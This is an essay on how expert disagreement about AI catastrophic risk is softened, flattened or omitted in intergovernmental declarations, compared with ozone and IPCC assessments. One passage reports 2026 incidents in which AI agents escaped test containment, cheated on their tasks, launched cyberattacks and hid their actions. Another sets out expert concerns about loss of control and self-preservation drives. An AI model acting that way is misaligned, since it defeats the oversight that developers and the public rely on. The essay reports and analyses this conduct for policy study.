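# How Expert Disagreement about AI Risk Enters and Changes in Intergovernmental Texts

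## What AI experts disagree about and how governments write joint texts

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint texts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most are declarations, also called statements or communiqués, which governments endorse at a meeting and which create no legal duty. The declarations come mainly from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United Nations General Assembly has also adopted resolutions, which are formal decisions its members make with or without a vote. The officials who draft these texts draw on experts, including academic researchers and the heads of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

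Some experts believe that AI could end human civilisation within decades, and others regard the idea as science fiction. They disagree about at least four questions: how likely catastrophic harm is, how soon it could come, what would cause it, and which harms governments should deal with first. A person can be alarmed about one of these and relaxed about another, so experts do not divide neatly into the worried and the unworried. "Catastrophic harm" means very large-scale harm, and most government texts use the phrase without defining it.

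### How likely, and how soon

The largest set of probability estimates dates from October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. In one question, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%; 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

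Three other versions of the question, each put to a random part of the sample, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was highest for the version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, even though that outcome cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment through AI in general, which includes it. Different people answered the two versions and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the inconsistency is still a reason to treat the figures as rough expressions of worry.

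Some researchers object to asking experts for the probability of extinction at all. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought that asking for this probability already promotes the idea that AI threatens extinction. About 20,000 people were invited and roughly one in seven answered, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Dietterich's objection is a stronger reason to doubt the level of the estimates than their spread, because a leading question might push everyone's estimate up but does not explain why researchers who read the same wording gave such different estimates.

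A smaller exercise in 2022 produced lower numbers. Its organisers asked domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction, to estimate the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so this record does not show which group to believe.

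Forecast dates depend even more on how the question is worded. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. Its organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that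 such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The published highlights don't include a probability of catastrophe.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, had earlier found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly equal shares of the variation in its forecasts. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The laboratory leaders may still be right. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR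 had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's model Mythos. Because median expert forecasts about AI go out of date quickly, government texts that rely on them do too.

### What would cause it

Probabilities this far apart usually come from different views of what an AI system is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and think a sufficiently advanced system will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The survey's percentages are rough, because the sample is small, only a tenth of those invited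 replied, and most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both.

Some of the best-known researchers in the field take the possibility of an uncontrollable agent seriously. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists; concentration of power; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but granted that the future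 "remains uncertain and debated". He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to fix the problem, but that he now sees a possible technical solution. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, became more worried after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%.

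Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has given the most explicit account of how advanced AI could cause harm. He argues that a machine pursues the objective people give it, but people are bad at specifying everything they care about, so a highly capable machine will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When Grace and colleagues put this argument to published AI researchers, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but on the whole respondents did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

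Laboratory leaders share much of this worry while building the systems in question. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the 2023 US Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described a spectrum of problems with a possible "threat to humanity as a whole" at its far end. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that year that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested an international expert body modelled on the climate panel. Both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023, as did Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Commercial interest makes the laboratories' testimony hard to weigh. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour that worried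 him.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the agent picture and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that no superhuman machine will appear overnight because progress comes gradually and in many areas at once, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He and Bengio disagree most sharply about incidents in 2026 that neither disputes, in which AI agents broke out of the closed test environments where companies had placed them. Bengio described agents that escaped containment, cheated on their tasks, launched cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done. LeCun blamed badly built test environments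 (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). More incidents of this kind will not settle the disagreement, because each side already has an explanation for them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also see AI as a tool, but they still think it poses risks worth worrying about. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that society has time to adapt, because a new method takes years to become a useful product and organisations take even longer to rearrange their work around it. They expect the dangers that arise when people use a powerful technology, such as accidents, misuse and entrenched inequality. They recommend resilience, meaning defences at the many points where someone could do damage, rather than trying to make the model itself safe against everything.

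The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, attribute the harms of AI to the conduct of companies. They argue that firms are already taking other people's data, exploiting low-paid workers, flooding the public with synthetic text and gathering power, and that none of this requires superintelligence. They see talk of a future machine takeover as a distraction that also makes the product look more impressive. Their argument is about framing, or how the problem is defined, so a probability estimate cannot answer it.

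### Which harms come first

The best evidence on AI researchers' priorities is a survey that deliberately left out questions about probabilities, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by careless or mistaken use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), while 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues read these results as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices, and as support for the view of AI as normal technology.

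The figure for existential risk is low partly because alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. All five categories together make up at most 12%, about the same as malicious use, and no single worry dominates the field.

The 3.4% does not contradict the 38% to 51% of the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name disinformation, which is certain and already here, as the top worry. The 2023 respondents showed this pattern when Grace and colleagues had them rate eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in the spread of false information and 73% in dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, while catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals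 ranked lower. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, goes further, arguing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to the end of the world has made the real harms worse. Bengio would reply that an irreversible harm deserves attention before it is certain. Neither position follows from the survey data, because both depend on how one weighs present harm against possible disaster.

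### From a host's draft to an agreed text

No institution turns this spread of opinion into a common view before diplomats start work. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it, and finds that no institution is responsible for the last of these in AI policy. Scientific assessments, in which appointed experts review existing research for governments, do the synthesis. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, note that where governments approve an assessment's summary line by line, as they do in the climate panel, they may shape what is "emphasized or softened". Governments choose every word of a declaration, and experts are rarely present when they negotiate it.

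The government that hosts the summit, chairs the G7 that year, or sponsors the UN resolution writes the first draft. That government decides which risks get their own paragraph and which appear in a subordinate clause, and other governments spend most of their effort reacting to that choice. They comment in several rounds. Negotiators put square brackets around disputed words and remove them as delegations trade one change for another. An official who cares about export controls may give way on a sentence about loss of control without having a view on whether it is true.

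When two delegations are stuck, someone usually proposes agreed language, which is wording that both accepted in an earlier text. Agreed language is hard to object to because a government that does so has to explain what has changed. Reusing it saves time and brings old wording into texts about new problems. An expert finding that is only a few months old has no agreed language, so its supporters have to persuade other delegations to accept new wording.

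Towards the end of negotiations, the host may use a silence procedure, in which it circulates the draft with a deadline, often of a day or a few days, and the text counts as accepted unless a government objects in time. Objecting, known as "breaking silence", is conspicuous, so a delegation will generally let the deadline pass if it has only mild doubts and object if its concerns are strong. Mild doubts therefore tend to go unrecorded, however many governments have them. The text is then adopted by consensus, which means that no government formally objects, even if some disagree. A government that is still dissatisfied can decline to sign at a summit or call for a vote in the General Assembly.

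Under these rules one determined government can keep a sentence out far more easily than it can get one in. Negotiators respond with wording that each side can read in its own way. The best-known example is Security Council resolution 242 of 1967, which called in English for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied" in the recent war, without "the" before "territories". Governments have argued ever since over whether that meant all of the territories. A milder example is the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in a 2024 General Assembly resolution, which Wasil and Durgin quote. It lists qualities such as "reliable", "inclusive" and "sustainable development-oriented". Governments worried about losing control of AI, about discrimination or about missing out on growth can each find their concern in that list.

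Governments have decent reasons to write ambiguous texts. The summit ends on a fixed day, a failure to agree embarrasses the host, and each delegation has to defend the text at home. Ambiguity can also keep rivals talking when precise wording would have ended the conversation. The problem comes later, when someone tries to act on the text and finds that the governments that signed it had agreed to different things.

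### Ways in which a claim can change

Readers can look for six kinds of change when an expert claim passes into a government text. Suppose an invented panel has written: "Within ten years, loss of control is more likely than terrorist misuse to cause a catastrophe, because we cannot yet verify what advanced systems are trying to do. Our estimates of the chance run from 1% to 30%." The rewritten versions below are also invented.

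| Change | What happens to the claim | What governments might write |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The claim disappears | "AI offers great opportunities for development." |
| Softening | The claim stays, in weaker words | "Advanced AI may raise questions of human oversight." |
| Loss of ranking | An ordered claim becomes a list | "Risks include misuse, bias and loss of control." |
| Loss of mechanism | The harm stays and its cause goes | "AI could cause catastrophic harm." |
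| Flattening | One wording replaces a range of views or probabilities | "Experts see a real risk of catastrophe." |
| Amplification | The claim returns stronger or more certain | "Without action, AI will cause a catastrophe." |

A single edit can make several of these changes at once. Rewording a claim as "AI could cause catastrophic harm", for example, removes its mechanism, ranking, date and range.

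These changes count as distortions only relative to a stated baseline that specifies which experts are being considered, what question they were answering, and when. For example, a declaration that called extinction the leading danger of AI would amplify that concern relative to the open answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected. It would also narrow the range of concerns in Bengio's speech to the Security Council, which included misuse and concentrated power. The purpose of a text also matters. A scientific assessment is supposed to report what experts think, while a declaration is supposed to record what governments will jointly endorse, so an omission that would be a fault in the assessment may be a normal part of reaching agreement on the declaration.

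### Five experts and one sentence

An invented example shows how flattening can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Five experts advising a summit put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is about 15%, and the highest estimate is 500 times the lowest. The host wants a sentence that all five will endorse.

| Proposed sentence | Experts who can sign |
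|---|---|
| "The chance of catastrophe is at least 20%." | 2 |
| "The chance of catastrophe is at least 5%." | 3 |
| "The chance of catastrophe is at least 1%." | 4 |
| "There is potential for catastrophic harm." | 5 |

The panel chooses the last sentence, which doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is. Five experts who all put the chance at 0.1% would have signed it, and so would five who all put it at 50%, so the panel's endorsement gives a reader no reason to move towards either figure. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. Someone who goes by the panel's median would reject it and someone who goes by the mean would adopt it, and both could cite the sentence in support.

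All five could also have signed a true and far more useful sentence, "our estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, with a median of 5%", so disagreement alone did not force the vague one. Scientific assessments can report such estimates, for example in calibrated language, which uses fixed words for degrees of likelihood. Governments have reasons to avoid this in a declaration. Opponents of a policy can cite whichever end of a published range supports their case, and a median leads people to ask what the government intends to do about the risk. A defender of the vague sentence can add that it was never meant as a measurement, and that it may be enough to get governments to commission an assessment that measures the risk. A critic can answer that ministers will quote the sentence for years as the finding of experts.

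If a sixth expert joins who, like LeCun, puts the chance at effectively zero, that expert will not sign "there is potential for catastrophic harm", and the group loses consensus. The host can most easily restore it by writing "some experts see potential for catastrophic harm". All six can accept that wording, which would still be true if four of them had said zero.

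## Ozone: scientific assessment and the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1990

In 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable group of chemicals, because of a theory that measurements had not yet confirmed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland had argued that CFCs, then used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foams, would thin the ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 12 km up. Ozone there absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

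### The Academy's estimates, 1976 to 1984

The size of the ozone loss depended on the rates of more than a hundred chemical reactions, many of which nobody had measured well. The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, estimated the eventual loss four times in eight years, each time assuming that emissions would stay roughly constant.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
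|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, with a 95% confidence range of 5–28% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Officials drew different conclusions from the 1976 figure, according to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*. The Academy's committee on impacts, under the statistician John Tukey, advised the government to spend up to two years improving the data before regulating. A federal task force thought the same findings confirmed its earlier worries and unanimously recommended that agencies start rule-making at once. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans.

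The estimate more than doubled in 1979, after laboratory measurements showed that ozone was more sensitive to chlorine than chemists had thought. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the Academy's panel expected half of the loss within thirty years, and that a British government report called such estimates doubtful. In the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), officials explained this disagreement to ministers, drawing on a review by the atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur. British models gave losses of 11%, 13% and 16%, close to the American figures, but the two countries' scientists disagreed about how far to trust a model that treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column. The officials accepted a five-year delay before any decision because it would add little to the eventual loss, although they expected the problems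 with the models to take longer than that to solve.

Better measurements of reaction rates later brought the estimate down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* concluded in March 1984 that the United States had banned spray cans "more out of fear than foresight". Rowland complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) that the CFC industry had "jumped all over those low numbers". The 1984 estimate lay wholly outside the Academy's 95% confidence range from five years earlier, so readers on both sides should have been wary of relying on the newest figure.

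A single global percentage also hid much of the variation in ozone loss, and scientists had made this simplification themselves before diplomats handled the figure. In one scenario calculated by Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a net loss of 2% combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down. The British scientists had objected to a global figure because the loss would also vary with latitude and season.

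### The Vienna Convention and the ozone hole

Representatives of 43 countries met in Vienna in March 1985, when the Academy's estimate was at its lowest. The United States hoped for an immediate ban on CFCs in spray cans. The governments agreed instead to study the problem, disclose their CFC production and meet again in 1987. The preamble of the resulting Vienna Convention refers only to the "potentially harmful impact" of changes in the ozone layer.

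Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Donald Heath, who ran an instrument on an American satellite, had seen the same drop but told the Los Angeles Times that his team had at first suspected a fault. None of the models in use showed an ozone hole. "The chemistry's not there," Rowland said. Some researchers blamed chlorine for the ozone loss, while others suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle.

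### What the negotiators did with the uncertainty

In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the American atmospheric scientist Daniel Albritton described what scientists told the negotiators who met in Montreal in September 1987. The scientists did not offer the ozone hole as a reason for the treaty, because they had not agreed on its cause. They also did not base their case on worldwide measurements, which experts disputed. Some pointed out that satellite data and some ground stations showed losses roughly where the theory predicted them. Others answered that the satellite's sensors drifted, that volcanic dust had disturbed some of the ground readings, and that six or seven years were too few to establish a trend.

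The scientists instead offered conditional predictions, which a delegate could accept even while doubting that any harm had begun. If CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. If governments froze emissions, the average loss would stay within about 2%, but losses would reach 4% at the latitude of Philadelphia and as much as 7% at the latitude of Oslo, well outside natural variation. Albritton thought this breakdown by latitude was perhaps the most telling thing the negotiators heard. Because most CFCs stay in the air for about a century, even a limited cut made immediately would achieve more than a drastic one made later.

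On 16 September 1987, 24 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and, by 1999, by 50%. The scientists had advised "a substantial reduction" without naming a percentage. The 50% was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, which had at first wanted little more than a freeze. The preamble is firmer than the Vienna Convention's, stating that emissions "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer in a way "likely to result in adverse effects". Its omission of any range of estimates is a fairly harmless case of flattening, since the obligations lay in the timetable and the case for cuts did not depend on any one estimate.

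Leaving out the ozone hole protected the treaty in case the hole proved to be natural, but the negotiators also agreed to cuts that turned out to be much too small to close it. To correct this kind of error, they included Article 6, which obliges governments to reconsider the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on reports from expert panels. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the existing cuts for every party without a new round of ratification, so a single government could not block the change.

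Two weeks after the signing, American scientists announced that research aircraft had found high levels of reactive chlorine where Antarctic ozone was disappearing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, published its recalibration of the disputed measurements. The panel found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, and that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced the same month that it would stop making them. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, extended the controls to other chlorine compounds and set up a fund to help developing countries comply.

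Scholars still disagree about whether policy followed the science. Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Merchants of Doubt*, describe regulations that governments based on science and adjusted as it advanced, while industry and other sceptics kept attacking the science. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, replies that governments took substantial action well before any consensus, some of it while the official estimates were falling. The dates support Pielke's account for the spray-can ban and the Vienna Convention, and Oreskes and Conway's for London. Montreal doesn't fit neatly into either account, because governments acted on predictions that most of the scientists supported, while those scientists still disagreed about what had already happened.

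### Who writes the ozone assessments

The parties set up four panels in 1989, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and merged the last two in 1990 into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. *Annex VI*, a document of the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, contains the original rules. On the science panel, a committee of the chairs chose the experts and wrote the executive summary, and the chapter chairs wrote the chapter summaries. The rules contain no step at which governments approve the text. A working group of governments then consolidated the four reports and drafted recommendations, so delegates who disliked the policy implications could dispute a separate document without changing the scientists' summary.

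Governments decide which questions each ozone assessment must answer, and they endorse the people who lead the panels, as they did for two new co-chairs in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/22*. But scientists settle the wording. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026), the science panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers meet to discuss the summary for policymakers and agree on its key messages. By contrast, at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, governments approve the summary line by line.

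The ozone arrangement is faster and keeps bargaining out of the summary, but it leaves most governments with little stake in the wording. The secretariat counted only six people from developing countries among the 66 who attended the science panel's review meeting. Such a summary depends on governments trusting scientists who mostly come from other countries. Governments have generally trusted the ozone scientists, perhaps because rich countries made most of the CFCs and agreed to pay for much of the transition away from them.

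### Industry on the technology panel

A government that wants to ban a refrigerant needs to know whether a substitute will work, what it costs and how soon factories can switch. Most of the people who know this work for companies that make or use the chemicals, and the technology panel and its specialist committees have included them from the start. Industry also funded some of the science. One chapter of the 1989 scientific assessment drew extensively on a study of CFC substitutes that fifteen CFC producers had organised and sponsored.

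Defenders of the arrangement say it worked because engineers who had to put the substitutes into practice could credibly tell governments that deeper cuts were feasible. Critics object that companies help to judge the products they sell. Environmental groups complained that the refrigeration experts favoured new fluorinated gases, which chemical companies could patent, over cheap hydrocarbons. The committee on methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that also destroys ozone, split for years over whether farmers had workable alternatives. Governments responded with rules on disclosing interests, but close ties remain. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's accounts, in 2025 the refrigeration committee met free of charge at Danfoss, which makes cooling components, and as a guest of the appliance maker Midea. The secretariat says such offers save money, and accepting a free meeting room is weak evidence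 that a committee's report is biased.

The direction of the bias probably mattered more than its existence. Pielke recounts that DuPont had identified a replacement for its main refrigerant by 1976 and later held more than twenty patents on CFC alternatives. A company with a substitute to sell gains when experts conclude that substitution is possible. Methyl bromide had no single profitable replacement, so the industry's experts had reason to find that farmers could not do without it.

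### Disagreement inside the assessments

*Discerning Experts*, by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, compares scientific assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It describes a pressure on assessors to speak with one voice, which it calls "univocality". Scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as a reason to do nothing. So assessors look for a statement that everyone can support, and tend to leave out views that do not fit it.

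An earlier article by members of the same team, *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, had applied this to ozone. It found that assessors were fairly good at describing uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as reaction rates. They had much more trouble with the possibility that the model itself lacked something important, and sometimes avoided the subject altogether. For example, the Academy's 1979 range of 5–28% covered errors in the inputs, but a range of that kind could not express the British scientists' main objection, which was to the design of the model.

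The models lacked the chemical reactions that occur on the surfaces of cloud particles. Chemists had considered such reactions in the 1970s, but they could not measure them well and mostly left them out. In the polar winter, ice clouds in the stratosphere turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns, producing the ozone hole. The assessors reported what they could calculate, so an effect they could not calculate got a weight of roughly zero. They were not concealing anything, and no diplomats edited their text.

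The ozone assessors handled the problem better after 1987. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* credits them with new ways of pooling what they knew when no adequate model existed. In 1989 they could not yet simulate the hole reliably, but they knew roughly how much chlorine the stratosphere had held before the hole appeared. They could therefore tell governments that Antarctic ozone would not recover until chlorine fell back to about that level, and that chlorine would keep rising under the Montreal cuts. Governments had this finding when they met in London.

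### How far the comparison with AI holds

The usual contrast, that ozone offered a measurable quantity, a few producers and available substitutes while AI offers none of these, is partly right. Ozone scientists in 1987 had a strong theory, but their observations were doubtful. A network of ground stations had measured ozone in the same way since 1958, yet experts still disagreed about what the readings showed. They did agree on what evidence would settle the question, so a recalibration and a few more years of data could settle it. AI researchers have plenty of observations but no accepted theory that turns them into a probability of catastrophe. The experts who disagree about the escapes of 2026 also have no agreed test to distinguish a dangerous agent from a badly built test environment.

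Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so the number of producers differs less from the CFC case than it may appear. CFC producers also kept secrets. The Soviet Union and its allies had not disclosed their output by early 1986, so every forecast lacked a basic input. But no company controlled access to the evidence of harm. British scientists found the ozone hole with ground-based instruments and needed nobody's permission to take the measurements. An outside researcher needs access from the developer to study how an unreleased AI model behaves, and the developer usually learns of an incident first.

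The analogy is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, whereas a company that gives up a more capable model loses what its customers pay for. The nearest equivalent would be a way to build equally capable systems that people can reliably control. If Bengio is right that this is possible, some developers might come to favour rules that their competitors could not yet meet, much as DuPont came to accept controls on CFCs.

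Two of the Montreal negotiators' methods do not depend on any of this. Experts who cannot agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what would follow if a trend continues, and governments can commit to reviewing a rule before they know whether it is strict enough. AI rules would need review much more often than every four years, because expert forecasts about AI go out of date so quickly. Governments would also need a rule to review, and the AI declarations since 2023 contain no figure comparable to the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut, which governments were able to raise to 100% three years later.

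## Climate: how governments negotiate the summaries of the IPCC

Unlike the ozone panels, the IPCC has its 195 member governments approve every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read instead of the full report, which can run to thousands of pages. Approving the summary gives governments a stake in the findings and a chance to edit them.

### From the outline to the final draft

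Every five to seven years, the IPCC's three working groups assess the published literature on climate science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. Governments influence each report before anyone writes it by approving an outline of chapter titles and bullet points. Kari De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, writes in De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022) that oil-producing countries have sometimes tried to keep the term "fossil fuel" out of the outline.

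Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the scientists who lead each working group select them and can add people whom nobody nominated. In its procedures, the IPCC (2018) asks these leaders to aim for a range of scientific views and normally to include at least two authors from developing countries. The authors, who are volunteers, send a first draft to outside experts to review, usually for eight weeks. They then send a second draft and a first version of the summary to both experts and governments for at least eight weeks. Governments comment once more on the revised summary before they meet. The authors answer review comments in writing (IPCC, 2024), and the panel later publishes the drafts, comments and answers. The procedures also require authors to describe conflicting views that have scientific support.

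### A week of line-by-line approval

Approval usually takes a week. Delegates go through the draft sentence by sentence, while authors sit on the podium and respond to requests for changes. If a few delegations can't agree, the chair can send them to a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. Longer disputes go to a contact group, chaired jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. De Pryck notes that a small group of countries dominates the discussion.

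In practice, authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they rely more on custom than on written rules. Live Science describes their power as a veto, and the IPCC (2024) says that their presence keeps every change consistent with the underlying report. The procedures provide only that the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, "should be consulted". According to De Pryck, governments that override the authors expose the panel to severe criticism, but authors also face strong pressure to compromise. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day.

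The authors needed a threat because their usual defence, showing that a change contradicts the chapters, does not work against deletions. When governments agree to cut a true sentence, the remaining text is still consistent with the chapters.

A government that disagrees with everyone else can ask the panel to record its view. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025) gives two examples from the 2007 mitigation summary. Austria used a footnote to reject a sentence about the share of electricity that nuclear power could supply, and Tuvalu used another to question a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects. Governments are usually reluctant to be named in the summary and prefer to have their reservations recorded in the minutes.

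Most of the editing seems to do little harm. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a text analysis that compared early drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014 with the final versions. Most summaries were longer and clearer after government review and had more examples, but in a handful of cases governments deleted large chunks of highly political material.

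### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use two scales of calibrated language. For confidence they choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. If they can also estimate a probability, they choose a likelihood term. Verma, Howgego and Padma list the seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
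| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms cover overlapping ranges. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", so a delegate can ask for the weaker term without making the sentence false. The percentages also don't all mean the same thing. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate some of them with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a result would occur in repeated trials, and others with Bayesian statistics, which concern how strongly one should believe a claim. Dethier concludes that a likelihood term expresses only how well the evidence fits the claim, on a standardised scale.

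Most readers do not interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities the terms conveyed. Only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. When the researchers printed the numbers beside the words, the share rose to 40%. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, though the IPCC means more than 90%. Members of the public put "very unlikely" at 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), though the IPCC means less than 10%.

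These errors shift readers' estimates towards 50% at both ends of the scale. The most important findings about climate change carry high probabilities, so readers take them to be less likely than the report states, even when negotiators have not changed them. However, the participants were members of the public, and an official who works with IPCC reports may know the definitions.

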